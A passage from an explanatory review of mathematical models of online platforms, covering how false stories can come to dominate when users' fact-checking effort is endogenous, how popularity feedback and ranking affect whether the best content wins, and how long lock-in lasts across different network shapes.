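These results assume that steps shrink over time. A feed that discounts old engagement has steps of constant size instead. For such a feed, Roth and Sandholm show that as this constant is made smaller, the process's long-run distribution concentrates around points to which some solution keeps returning. This is weaker than convergence. In the swapped example, the points are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the result does not exclude 0.5 or determine how much time the platform spends near each point.

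### Three or more kinds of content

Danenberg and Fudenberg's model needs to track only one number, the share of true stories. They note that if some stories were always more interesting than others, the platform would be an urn with more colours. The random path would still follow an inclusion, but one that describes several shares at once and is harder to analyse. A single share can return to an earlier value only by reversing direction, whereas two or more shares can move in a loop without reversing. Such a loop can be internally chain transitive, so the theorem of Benaïm and colleagues would no longer guarantee convergence.

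Suppose a platform has posts in three formats, A, B and C, and each user adds one post in the format with the highest payoff. B does well when A is common, C when B is common, and A when C is common. Each format also suffers twice as much from the format that does well against it. The payoff from posting B, for example, is A's share minus twice C's share. Starting with four posts in A, one in B and two in C, and breaking ties in favour of the next format in the cycle, the numbers are:

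| Stage | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| After a run of B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| After a run of C | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| After a run of A | 32 | 8 | 16 | 56 |

The platform now has the same mix as at the start but is eight times as large, and the cycle begins again. If only posts in format A were accurate, and quality meant the share of accurate posts, quality would fall from 57% to 29% and then 14%, return to 57%, and repeat forever. Each cycle takes eight times as many posts as the last, so someone watching for a limited time might think the platform had settled. An exactly even mix is also a steady state, but any small departure from it grows.

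*Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies cycles of this kind. In its model, people of several types arrive one at a time, see what fraction of earlier arrivals chose each option, and choose the option that is best for their type. The possible mixes of choices divide into regions, and within each region everyone of a given type chooses the same option. On average, the mix moves straight towards the one that these choices would produce if they continued. If that mix lies inside the region, it is a stable steady state. Otherwise, the path reaches the region's border.

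The path's next move depends on the drifts on the two sides of the border. If both carry the path across, it enters the next region and heads for a new target. If both point towards the border, the path can slide along it and may come to rest where some people are indifferent between two options. Such a resting point corresponds to the stable threshold in the one-share example.

Vyas and colleagues prove that the process always converges when there are two options and finitely many thresholds. For more than two options, with payoffs that are linear in the shares, they prove that a path that crosses from region to region and returns exactly to its starting point can form an internally chain transitive loop. In a simulation with four options, the mix kept cycling and each cycle took longer than the last, as in the example above.

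Vyas and colleagues also apply the model to a service with a free standard queue, a paid moderate queue and a more expensive premium queue. Some customers choose by cost and congestion. Others compare themselves with people in the other queues, and their preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. For the prices analysed, this kind of cycle is possible only if more than two-thirds of customers choose by comparison. If some customers avoid crowds, the required fraction can be just over half. Even then, the process may settle at a mix where some customers are indifferent, depending on where it starts.

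Sometimes the inclusion allows so many directions that it gives no useful prediction. Benaïm and colleagues discuss a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player cooperates when ahead on average payoff so far and defects when behind. The two averages become equal, but the inclusion then allows a move towards any possible pair of payoffs, so it can't determine whether the players end up cooperating. Benaïm and colleagues prove that the average payoffs converge to those of mutual cooperation if both players tolerate being slightly behind and at least one of them changes behaviour gradually.

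## Can a platform fill with false stories when users prefer true ones?

Yes, false stories can fill the platform in two ways in Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, where users prefer to share true stories but checking them takes effort. In the collapse described in the first section, users stop sharing once true stories become rare, and quality (the proportion of stories on the platform that are true, counting copies) falls to about 17%. Alternatively, users keep sharing, but only the most exciting stories, which can push quality below the proportion of true stories among new posts.

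### What happens in one period

In the version of 31 August 2026, each period begins when a new user draws one story at random from everything on the platform. The user immediately sees whether the story is mildly or very interesting. Interest depends on personal taste, so the next user may react differently to the same story. A true story seems very interesting with probability 1/2, and a false one with a higher probability, δ.

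The user then chooses a level of attention, a, from 0 to 1, which is how actively they check whether the story is true, such as by looking for inconsistencies or consulting a trusted source. A false story has credibility θ. With probability 1 − θ, it is so crude that anyone recognises it without effort. Otherwise the user catches it with probability a, so a false story passes inspection with probability θ(1 − a). True stories always pass, so a user who spots a problem knows that the story is false, but a story that passes could be either.

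Finally, the user decides whether to share. Sharing a true, mildly interesting story gives a payoff of 1. The payoff rises by b if the story is very interesting and falls by µ if it is false. Attention reduces the user's payoff by βa², whether or not they share. Danenberg and Fudenberg assume that µ is greater than 1 + b, so nobody wants to share a story they know is false, however interesting it is. Each share adds ρ copies of the story, and one new true story and κ new false ones arrive whether or not the user shares.

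Their main example uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Reach: copies added by one share | 40 |
| κ | New false stories per period | 5 |
| θ | Credibility of false stories | 0.9 |
| δ | Chance that a false story seems very interesting | 0.65 |
| µ | Loss from a story being false | 2.6 |
| b | Bonus for a very interesting story | 0.9 |
| β | Cost of attention | 1 |

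In this example, sharing a true story earns 1 if it is mildly interesting and 1.9 if it is very interesting. Sharing a false story loses 1.6 if it is mildly interesting but only 0.7 if it is very interesting.

### When checking is worth the effort

Let q be the chance that a story of a given interest level is false, and L the loss from sharing a false story of that level. A little more attention catches falsehoods at a rate of qθ and saves L each time, so its marginal benefit is qθL. Its marginal cost is 2βa. A user who intends to share anything that passes inspection therefore chooses:

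a = qθL/(2β)

Danenberg and Fudenberg restrict the parameters so that this is always below 1. The chance q depends on the share of true stories, y. For very interesting stories, q is 2δ(1 − y)/(y + 2δ(1 − y)), and for mildly interesting ones the formula has 1 − δ in place of δ.

If half the stories in the example are true, a very interesting story is false 57% of the time and a mildly interesting one 41%. Yet users give less attention to the very interesting story (0.18 against 0.30), because the bonus makes up for much of the loss if the story turns out to be false.

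As true stories become rarer, users check more carefully. Their attention to mildly interesting stories rises from 0.24 when 59% of stories are true to 0.33 when 46% are. But the expected payoff from sharing also falls. With G as the gain from sharing a true story of the given level, this payoff, net of the cost of checking, is:

(1 − q)G − qθL(1 − a) − βa²

When it reaches zero, users are better off ignoring stories of that level, neither checking nor sharing them. Their attention drops at that point from its peak to zero.

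In the example, users stop sharing mildly interesting stories first. When 40% of stories are true, users would lose 0.11 on average by sharing mildly interesting stories that pass inspection, but they gain 0.27 by sharing very interesting ones that pass. Yet more of the very interesting stories are false (66%, compared with 51% of the mildly interesting ones).

Two thresholds therefore divide the possible mixes of true and false stories into three regions. Below about 27.5% true, users share nothing. Between 27.5% and 45.8%, they share only very interesting stories, and above 45.8% they share both kinds. Any story they share has passed inspection.

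When a very interesting story is especially likely to be false, the thresholds can come in the opposite order, so that users in the middle region share mildly interesting stories but not very interesting ones. In one set of parameters that Danenberg and Fudenberg examine, the order switches when δ rises above about 0.647.

### What sharing does to the mix

Let T be the probability that a user draws and shares a true story in a given period, and F the same probability for a false one. An average period adds 1 + ρT true stories and 1 + κ + ρ(T + F) stories in total, so the drift is:

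g(y) = 1 + ρT − y(1 + κ + ρ(T + F))

We can rewrite this to separate the effect of new posts from the effect of sharing. Let d be users' discernment, which is the probability of sharing a true story once they have drawn it, minus the same probability for a false story. In symbols, d = T/y − F/(1 − y), and the drift becomes:

g(y) = 1 − (1 + κ)y + ρy(1 − y)d

The first part, 1 − (1 + κ)y, pulls the share towards 1/(1 + κ), the proportion of true stories among new posts. The last term is the effect of sharing. It raises the drift if discernment is positive and lowers it if negative.

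| True stories on the platform | What users share | Chance of sharing a true story once drawn | Chance of sharing a false story once drawn | Discernment | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 35% | Very interesting only | 50% | 45.5% | 0.045 | −0.69 |
| 45% | Very interesting only | 50% | 47.2% | 0.028 | −1.42 |
| 50% | Both kinds | 100% | 70.2% | 0.298 | +0.98 |
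| 58.9% | Both kinds | 100% | 73.8% | 0.262 | 0 |
| 70% | Both kinds | 100% | 78.2% | 0.218 | −1.37 |

Without sharing, the drift is 1 − 6y, which is zero when one story in six is true. If users share both true and false stories, it is zero when about 58.9% are true. At that point, an average period adds 24.6 true stories and 17.1 false ones, which keeps the mix at 58.9% true. Even at this better steady state, users share almost three-quarters of the false stories they draw, and they improve the mix only because they share all the true ones.

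Users' discernment jumps from under 0.03 to about 0.3 when they start sharing mildly interesting stories as well as very interesting ones. Their discernment is then the sum of the contributions from each kind. If half the stories are true, mildly interesting stories contribute 0.278 and very interesting ones only 0.019. Users filter mildly interesting stories much better because fewer of the false stories fall into that group and users check that group more carefully.

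The platform can therefore fill with false stories once true ones become scarce. Users first give up the kind of sharing that did nearly all the good in raising the proportion of true stories. The remaining sharing is too weak to offset the inflow of five false stories for every true one, so that proportion keeps falling until users stop sharing completely.

### Two outcomes from the same start

The threshold at 45.8% is a repelling steady state, because the drift is about +1.4 just above it and about −1.5 just below it. At the 27.5% threshold the drift is negative on both sides, so the share can fall past it. The only possible limits are therefore 16.7% and 58.9%.

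If more than 27.5% of stories are true at the start, the platform can reach either limit. With 100 stories at the start, half of them true, one shared false story lowers the proportion of true stories to 35%, as in the first section. If the second user also shares a false story, 52 of 192 stories are true, or 27.1%, and nobody ever shares again. The probability that the first two users both share false stories is about 0.35 × 0.30, or roughly 10%. Longer sequences can have the same result, so the total chance of ending at 16.7% is higher.

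By a rough calculation, if half of a platform's stories are true, the random part of all future changes in that share has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when the platform has 1,000 stories, and 0.9 points when it has 100,000. The starting share is about 4 points above the repelling threshold, so the share on the larger platform would almost certainly reach 58.9%.

Lock-in is also stronger at the low limit, because once sharing stops, no random events can reverse the decline. At 58.9%, users still share false stories, so an unlucky run could in principle push the platform below the repelling threshold. With 10,000 stories, that would take about 66 users in a row sharing false ones.

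### When sharing makes the platform worse

In the main example, quality in the low outcome is no worse than in the supply of new stories. Quality can fall below that level if users share only very interesting stories. They then share half of the true stories they draw, because half seem very interesting, and a fraction δθ(1 − a) of the false ones. If δθ is above 1/2 and users pay little attention, they share false stories at a higher rate than true ones. Discernment is then negative, and each share lowers quality on average.

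Danenberg and Fudenberg give an example with three new false stories per period, µ = 1.55, b = 0.45 and δ = 0.8, keeping θ at 0.9 and β at 1. A user who shares a very interesting story now gains 1.45 if it is true and loses only 0.10 if it is false. So even a user who prefers true stories to false ones has good reason to share it without much checking.

With these values, sharing only very interesting stories lowers quality whatever the platform's mix of true and false stories. The platform can converge to the resulting steady state if the reach is between about 15.6 and 42.2. At a reach of 20, it can settle with only 13.7% of its stories true, although 25% of new posts are, so it would contain a larger share of true stories if nobody shared anything. Users there share 50% of the true stories they draw and 69% of the false ones. About 91% of very interesting stories are false, but sharing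 those that pass inspection still has a positive expected payoff.

The same platform can instead settle at about 42% true stories, with users sharing both true and false ones. In this example, too, the limit it reaches depends on chance. At the lower limit, unlike in the main example, users are still active and share most of the false stories they see.

This harmful effect never occurs when users share only the mildly interesting stories. They again share half of the true stories, but fewer than half of the false stories are mildly interesting, so discernment is positive even if nobody checks any stories. Discernment is also positive when users share both kinds, because they share every true story but not every false one.

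### Which limits are possible

To find the limits for any set of parameters, one can start by assuming that users follow the same sharing rule at every mix of true and false stories. Danenberg and Fudenberg show that the share of true stories would then converge to a single value, which they call a quasi steady state. It is a real steady state only if users would choose that rule at that value. In the main example, if users always shared only very interesting stories, the share of true stories would converge to about 24%. But users stop sharing when the share is below 27.5%, so the platform cannot settle at 24%.

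Depending on the parameters, between zero and three quasi steady states can lie in their own regions. When three do, the platform can end in any of three stable outcomes: no sharing and a low proportion of true stories, one kind of sharing and an intermediate proportion, or both kinds of sharing and a high proportion.

The threshold for very interesting stories can also be a limit, but only if sharing them turns the drift from positive to negative, so that the drift moves the share back toward the threshold from both sides. Danenberg and Fudenberg give an example with a reach of 20, 12 new false stories per period, µ = 1.55, b = 0.45 and δ = 0.65, again with θ = 0.9 and β = 1. The threshold is about 7.3% true stories. If nobody shares at this threshold, the drift is +0.048, because about 7.7% of new posts are true. If users share very interesting stories there, the drift is −0.033.

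The platform stays at 7.3% only if users follow the sharing rule in about 59% of periods, which they are willing to do because they are indifferent between sharing and not sharing. This example has no other stable steady state, so the platform ends there whatever its starting mix.

The same threshold can be a limit when users below it share only mildly interesting stories. Users at the threshold are then indifferent between sharing only those and sharing very interesting stories too. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's example of this, about 30% of stories are true.

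The threshold for mildly interesting stories cannot be a stable limit. Sharing those stories always adds to discernment, so the drift is higher just above the threshold than just below it, whereas a stable limit would require it to be lower just above.

When checking stories takes more effort, the proportion of true stories falls at one type of limit and rises at the other. It falls where users strictly prefer one sharing rule, because they check less. It rises at a stable threshold, because sharing becomes less attractive and users need a higher proportion of true stories to remain indifferent.

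General theorems for urns that change their rules then imply that the share converges with probability 1 to a stable steady state, and that each such state has a positive probability of being the limit. The one exception is when the platform starts in the no-sharing region and 1/(1 + κ) also lies in that region. Users then never start sharing, and the share always converges to 1/(1 + κ). If 1/(1 + κ) lies above the region, new posts raise the share until users start sharing, and every stable steady state is possible.

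### How realistic are the assumptions?

There is good evidence that people prefer to share true stories. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports on four large experiments in which truthful messages were more likely to be shared than false ones. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2026), an earlier and longer version of their paper, also cites an estimated model of sharing by Guriev and colleagues, in which people share more when they believe a story is true. Danenberg and Fudenberg's own model makes the stronger assumption that users dislike sharing falsehoods so much that no story is interesting enough to make up for it. Someone who knowingly shares a false story because it is funny or helps their political side does not fit this assumption.

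There is also some evidence that people check more when falsehoods are common. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd ran two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven (*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*). The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they looked at before accepting a new claim. This matches the rise in attention in the model, at least until users stop sharing. It is weaker evidence about adults scrolling through a feed, who lose nothing by ignoring a doubtful story.

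Users in the model also know exactly what share of stories is currently true. Danenberg and Fudenberg defend this assumption as an approximation for a platform whose mix changes slowly and where people soon learn whether recent stories were true. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and faster ones, on whichever type was rarer, which suggests that they had learned roughly what to expect. Their expectations also persisted somewhat, so real users probably react to changes with a delay.

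A delay in users' learning would matter most on a young platform, where the mix of stories changes fastest. Suppose the share of true stories in the main example falls from 50% to 35%, but users still behave as if it were 50%. They continue to share both kinds, and the drift is +1.6 instead of −0.7, so the platform tends to recover. Slow learning could also do harm, because users who have come to expect mostly false stories might stay silent after the mix improves. The model's probabilities for small platforms are therefore less reliable than its list of possible limits.

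Users also ignore the effect of their own sharing on what others see later. This seems reasonable on a large platform, but on a small one, a user who cared about its future might hold back a doubtful story. Danenberg and Fudenberg note that the payoffs could partly reflect such concerns, for example if people share true stories because they want later readers to react well. But the payoffs are fixed, so users don't become more careful when their choices matter more.

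The model's least realistic assumption is that the platform picks stories at random, without ranking them. A widely shared story appears more often only because it has more copies. The model also does not include a share count for each story, so it cannot represent a single story going viral or becoming more believable through repetition. Dasaratha and He's model does include popularity ranking, through the virality weight λ.

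Real feeds rank stories heavily. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied the recommendation code that X published in 2023, which ranks posts by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different reactions. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. X's published weights of August 2026 cut the weight for replies to 5.

A post can therefore rank highly because of quick reactions alone. Li and Gao compared posts from the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% with posts linking to high-credibility sources. In their simulations, low-credibility posts received less exposure when the ranking rule required some predicted replies or quotes before promoting a post. They compared ranking rules with one another rather than with random selection,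 so their results do not show how far X's ranking departs from the random draw in the model. They also judged sources, not individual stories.

Even a small departure from equal exposure could matter. Suppose the feed in the main example shows each copy of a false story 20% more often than each copy of a true one, and users know the mix in their feeds. The better steady state then disappears. Wherever users still share both kinds, the proportion of true stories falls, so the platform always ends with 16.7% true stories. The better state exists only if the extra exposure for false stories is below about 15%. If the feed instead shows each copy of a true story 20% more often, the better steady state rises from 59% true stories to about 68%.

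Reach also varies in practice, whereas in the model every share adds the same number of copies, regardless of who shares the story or whether it is true. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) examined over 100 million COVID-related retweets from three years. Users who spread factual content gained followers quickly during major events such as vaccine rollouts, while those who shared misleading content tended to gain followers faster at other times. The effect of a share can therefore depend on the accuracy of the user's earlier posts and on the news at the time. A model with fixed reach leaves out this second feedback loop.

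## When does the best content win, and is lock-in permanent?

The best item gets the largest share on every run if popularity raises an item's chances no more than proportionally and the platform does not also rank items by popularity. When popularity has a stronger effect than this, an item with an early lead can beat a better one. Whether this lock-in is permanent depends mainly on how long the platform keeps counting past popularity, and on whether items can still gain attention for reasons other than popularity.

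### Markets where users try before they adopt

In a trial-offer market, each user picks an item to try and then decides whether to adopt it, for example by downloading a song after listening to it. An item's quality is the probability that a user who tries it adopts it. Researchers first used this model to reproduce the results of the Music Lab experiment.

Users don't know an item's quality before they try it, so their choice depends on its visibility and popularity. Visibility, v, measures how likely people are to try whatever appears in the item's position on the page. Popularity, φ, is the item's share of all adoptions so far. A user tries item i with a probability proportional to vᵢφᵢʳ, where r is the strength of the popularity effect. If one item is twice as popular as another and equally visible, users are twice as likely to try it when r is 1, about 1.4 times as likely when r is 0.5,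 and four times as likely when r is 2.

Popularity changes only when someone adopts an item, so we can ignore trials that end in rejection. The probability that the next adoption is of item i is then:

pᵢ = vᵢqᵢφᵢʳ / (the sum of vⱼqⱼφⱼʳ over all items j)

The drift of item i's share is pᵢ − φᵢ. At a steady state this is zero, so vᵢqᵢφᵢʳ⁻¹ must have the same value for every item that still has a share. If r is not 1, solving for φᵢ shows that these items' shares are proportional to:

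(vᵢqᵢ)^(1/(1−r))

Suppose two equally visible items have qualities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the better item has u adoptions for each adoption of the other, the odds that it gets the next adoption are 1.5uʳ. The ratio is steady when 1.5uʳ = u.

| Strength of popularity effect (r) | Better item's share when both items survive | Type of steady state | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Stable | 60% and 40% |
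| 0.5 | 69% | Stable | 69% and 31% |
| 0.75 | 84% | Stable | 84% and 16% |
| 1 | None | – | Better item's share goes to 100% |
| 1.25 | 16% | Repelling | Either item can take over |
| 2 | 40% | Repelling | Either item can take over |
| 3 | 45% | Repelling | Either item can take over |

The slope of the drift at the steady states in the table is r − 1, so they are stable when r is below 1 and repelling when it is above 1. Quality still matters when r is above 1, because it sets the share of adoptions the better item needs to keep growing. At r = 2, the better item tends to gain share if it has more than 40% of adoptions and lose share if it has less.

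*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* derives the same formula for any number of items. It proves that if r is between 0 and 1 and the ranking is fixed, the shares always converge to the values the formula gives, however appealing each item looked at the start. If r is above 1, the shares still converge, but the steady state in which every item survives is unstable. For the r = 2 example, the paper's solution of the differential equation also puts the boundary between the two outcomes at 40%.

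The 40% boundary is exact only for the differential equation. On a young platform, chance can move the better item's share across it. If each item starts with five adoptions, the better one starts well above the boundary, but by a rough calculation the worse one still takes over in about 14% of runs.

Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues proved in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) that when r = 1, the best item's share goes to 100% if the platform lists items in order of quality. This can take a long time. In the example, the weaker item's adoptions grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the better item's, so the weaker item would still have a share of about 1% after a million adoptions. If the two items have equal quality and visibility, the market is a Pólya urn and the final split is random.

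A stronger popularity effect (a higher r) helps users if the better item wins. In the example, 50% of trials end in adoption when r is 0, 52% when r is 0.5, and 60% in the long run when r is 1. When r is 2, the adoption rate is 60% if the better item takes over and 40% if the worse one does.

A weak popularity effect can also do slight harm. *Popularity Signals* gives an example in which two items have qualities of 1 and 0.4, and the better one also looks more appealing at first. Without popularity information, users try the weaker item 0.3 times for each trial of the better one, and 86% of trials end in adoption. When r is 0.5, the popularity signal raises that ratio to 0.4 in the long run, and adoption falls to 83%.

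### When the platform ranks by popularity

The results above assume that each item keeps its position on the page. Position alone can change the winner, because at r = 1 the item with the highest product of visibility and quality takes over. To imitate the Music Lab, *Popularity Signals* uses a visibility of 0.83 for the first position and 0.48 for the sixth. An item of quality 0.4 in the first position would therefore beat one of quality 0.6 in the sixth.

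If the platform puts the most popular item first, popularity affects users through both the adoption counts and the item's position. This can create two long-run states even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.5 in the two-item example and the top position is twice as visible as the second. If the better item is on top, its share settles at 90%. If the worse item is on top, its share settles at 64%, so it stays on top. The drift jumps at an even split and points away from it on both sides, so early events determine which item stays on top.

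The simulations in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* show the same effect with 50 songs and a million visitors per run. When the platform listed songs by quality, downloads varied little between runs for r up to 1, but varied a lot at r = 1.25. When it listed them by popularity, downloads varied much more than under the quality listing at r = 1, and somewhat more at r = 0.5. Listing by popularity did worst when r was 2 and the best songs looked least appealing, producing about a third as many downloads as listing by quality. However, a platform can list items by quality only if it can measure quality.

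Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, study ranking by popularity when users compare several items. In their model, quality is the ranking users would agree on if popularity did not influence them. Each user inspects K items and picks the best. The chance of inspecting an item is proportional to 1/rankᵅ, where rank is the item's current popularity rank and α is the strength of the popularity bias.

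With ten items, K = 2 and α = 1, four popularity orders are stable. One is correct, and the other three misorder only the top two or three items. Mistakes affect the best items first because position matters most at the top. Here first place gets twice the exposure of second, while ninth gets only 11% more than tenth. In simulations, wrong orders were about as common as the correct one when K was too small, even if all the items started equal.

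A mild popularity bias can be harder to overcome than a strong one. If α is between 0 and 1, the K needed to guarantee the correct order grows without limit as the list gets longer. Users of a long list rarely inspect both of the top two items, so they seldom notice when the second is better, while the first benefits from its extra exposure. If α is above 1, users inspect both often enough that a fixed K works for a list of any length. The disadvantage is that the best item then gets most of the attention.

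Users who always pick the most popular item make it more likely that an item other than the best one wins. Suppose there are 50 items, and all other users inspect two at random and pick the better one. According to Gaeta and colleagues' formula, the second-best item can then hold first place permanently if about one user in 1,200 always picks the most popular item.

In an earlier simulation, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) found popularity more helpful (*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*). Their items had quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each choice depended on either an item's popularity rank or its quality, and they measured average quality across all choices. This average is about 0.67 if all choices depend on quality and 0.5 if all depend on popularity. Average quality was highest when about 40% of choices depended on popularity and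 α was 1. Choices based on quality moved good items up the ranking, and choices based on popularity then gave those items more exposure. At α = 2, the ranking settled too early, and average quality was lower.

The two papers disagree partly because they measure success differently. If the two best items swap places, Gaeta and colleagues count the outcome as a failure, but the average quality that Nematzadeh and colleagues measure hardly changes. Popularity ranking is therefore a bigger problem for the creator of the best item than for a typical user, unless a very poor item gets to the top.

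Letting users try more items also helps. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) extends the trial-offer model to users who can sample several items before deciding. In its simulations, the extra sampling improved results more under popularity ranking than under quality ranking, unless the chance of continuing depended too strongly on quality.

Creators can strengthen reinforcement by reacting to it. In *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025) let creators choose the quality of their next item, where quality is again the chance of adoption after a trial. Suppose quality q costs a creator q²/2. The most profitable quality then equals the creator's expected share of trials, so popular creators invest more and extend their lead. With fixed visibility, a creator's next share of trials is proportional to the current share raised to the power 2r. Several outcomes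 are therefore possible once r is above 0.5, whereas only one would be possible if quality were fixed.

### How final is a win?

When r is above 1, the winner eventually gets every new adoption. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, show why with a method that gives each item its own clock. An item with k adoptions gets its next one after a random time that averages 1/(qkʳ). If the clocks run independently, the order of adoptions has exactly the same probabilities as in the trial-offer market with equal visibility.

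At r = 2, the expected total waiting time for an item that starts with one adoption is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/q, or about 1.64/q, so the item gets infinitely many adoptions in a finite time. Whichever item does this first wins permanently, because the other has received only a finite number by then and never gets another. The better item's waits are shorter on average, but a few long ones at the start can make it lose. At r = 1, the waiting times add up to infinity, so both items keep gaining adoptions forever, even if one item's share goes to zero.

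It can take a long time for one item to gain a permanent lead. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, studied when two competing items are tied for the last time. If the items differ in quality, the chance of another tie after t adoptions falls only in proportion to 1/t when r = 2, but at least exponentially in the square root of t when r = 0.5.

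The repelling steady state explains these long contests. In the two-item example, the better item can stay near 40% for a long time before it pulls ahead, so the two items tie at 50% late in the contest. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) points out that the loser may still gain a few adoptions even after the outcome is clear. An observer might therefore see some movement on a platform that is already locked in permanently.

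### Lock-in that eventually ends

The clock argument assumes that every past adoption keeps affecting later ones and that further success requires popularity. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, users can engage with any number of channels each period, and only the previous period's engagement affects what they do next.

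The probability that a user engages with a channel is a weighted average of three numbers: the proportion of the user's contacts who engaged with the channel last period (counting influential contacts more), the channel's share of all engagement last period, and the channel's quality. Quality here is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that represents how much attention the content attracts on its own.

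Suppose first that quality has no weight. Once everyone engages with one channel and nobody engages with any other, that pattern repeats in every future period. Ravazzi and colleagues prove that the platform always ends in such a monopoly if every user can influence every other, directly or through contacts. Any channel with at least one engaged user at the start can win.

A channel's chance of winning depends on who its early supporters are and how many there are. In one example with two communities, the first gives 8% of its social attention to the second, and the second gives 42% to the first. If social influence alone decided the outcome, a channel supported by everyone in the first community and nobody in the second would have an 84% chance of winning. The platform's popularity feedback can increase or reduce this advantage.

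Lock-in is not permanent if every user gives quality some weight and every channel's quality is strictly between 0 and 1. Any pattern of engagement can then follow any other, so the ergodic theorem applies and the platform has a unique long-run distribution. But if the weight on quality is small, the platform can take extremely long to approach that distribution. It is then metastable, meaning it spends long periods near one monopoly before moving to another.

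One of Ravazzi and colleagues' simulations has 20 users and three channels with qualities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. In one version, quality has a weight of only 0.001. When everyone engages with only the best channel, there is about a 2% chance that someone will do something different in the next period, so an exact monopoly lasts about 50 periods on average. Most interruptions involve one user and soon end. By a rough calculation, a different channel takes over about once every 2,000 periods.

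The same calculation suggests that each channel dominates for a share of the time equal to its share of total quality, or 10%, 40% and 50% for the three channels. Popularity averaged over a very long time would therefore reflect quality. At a typical moment, though, one channel has nearly all the engagement, and half the time it isn't the best one.

Popularity follows quality more closely when quality has more weight. In simulations with 500 users and five channels, higher-quality channels were consistently more popular when quality had a weight of 0.8. At a weight of 0.1, the channels' popularity overlapped, and a lower-quality channel sometimes became very popular.

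Ravazzi and colleagues compared their model with data from 21 French news channels on YouTube, using each channel's weekly share of the group's views between June 2020 and July 2023. The weekly shares were irregular, but for most channels the average share since the start of the period stabilized. Two channels, Le Parisien and Le HuffPost, kept trending up or down, which the model cannot explain if each channel's quality is fixed.

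The YouTube data are weak evidence for the model. An average over about 160 weeks changes little when one more week is added, so it will look fairly steady unless there is a strong trend. A Pólya urn's share also settles, even though its long-run value depends on early luck. The researchers did not measure the channels' quality or estimate how much weight users gave it, so the data can't show whether the most viewed channels were the best. They also selected channels that published a lot and without interruption, which excludes any that failed early. They said they aimed to explain possible mechanisms, not to predict the success of particular channels.

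### The shape of the network

In the models so far, every item competes for the attention of the same users. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when the connections between users limit where posts can spread. They combined four network shapes with two ranking rules, newest first and most reshared first, and ran each combination ten times.

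Each simulation had 10,000 accounts and ran for 10,000 steps, with one account active per step. An active user could write a post or reshare one from a feed with ten places, but only if the post's quality was above that user's minimum. Quality meant how informative a post was, and ranged from −1 to +1. The outcome was exposure-weighted quality, the average quality of the posts users saw, counting each view separately.

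| Network shape | Platform used as a label | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected to everyone | TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |
| Users following other users | Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| Users, groups and pages | Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Users in separate groups | Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |

In the fully connected network, every new post is a candidate for every feed. When the most reshared posts come first, the earliest posts fill the ten places in each feed and collect all the reshares, so later posts can't displace them. Users saw only 0.2% of posts, about nine of the roughly 4,500 in each run, compared with 16.9% when the newest posts came first.

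Chance, more than low quality, determined which posts got locked in. Exposure-weighted quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs, and the best run beat the average under newest-first ranking. If post quality were spread evenly between −1 and +1, averages of nine random posts would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.19. The highest and lowest of ten such averages would typically differ by about 0.6, close to the observed difference of 0.68. Popularity ranking in this network therefore did little more than pick a few early posts at random and show them to everyone.

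Popularity ranking slightly improved quality in the follower network and in the network of users, groups and pages. Posts in these two networks usually had to pass through several users to spread widely, and each user reshared only posts above a minimum quality. A high reshare count was therefore better evidence of quality than in the fully connected network, where a post could reach every feed before anyone had judged it.

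The lack of any effect in the network of separate groups is less informative, because so few posts competed for places in feeds that the ranking rule could make little difference. The network had 10,000 users but only 2,000 links between users and groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group. Under both rules, users saw only 0.8% of posts.

The platform names are labels for network shapes, and the simulations were not calibrated to those companies' products. Saeed and colleagues used the same posting and resharing rates for all four networks and did not personalise the simulated feeds. The popularity rule also did not include a post's age, whereas real feeds usually combine popularity with recency and other signals. Even a modest preference for newer posts could let those posts displace the early winners in the fully connected network. Each account was active only once on average,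 so the runs were too short to show how long the lock-in would last.

### Strength, inflow and memory

Three differences between these models explain most of their conflicting results. The first is the strength of reinforcement. In the trial-offer market with r below 1, an unpopular item gets more trials than it would if trials were proportional to popularity, so a good item can recover from a bad start. In the fully connected network, nobody sees a post outside the top ten, so its quality can't help it.

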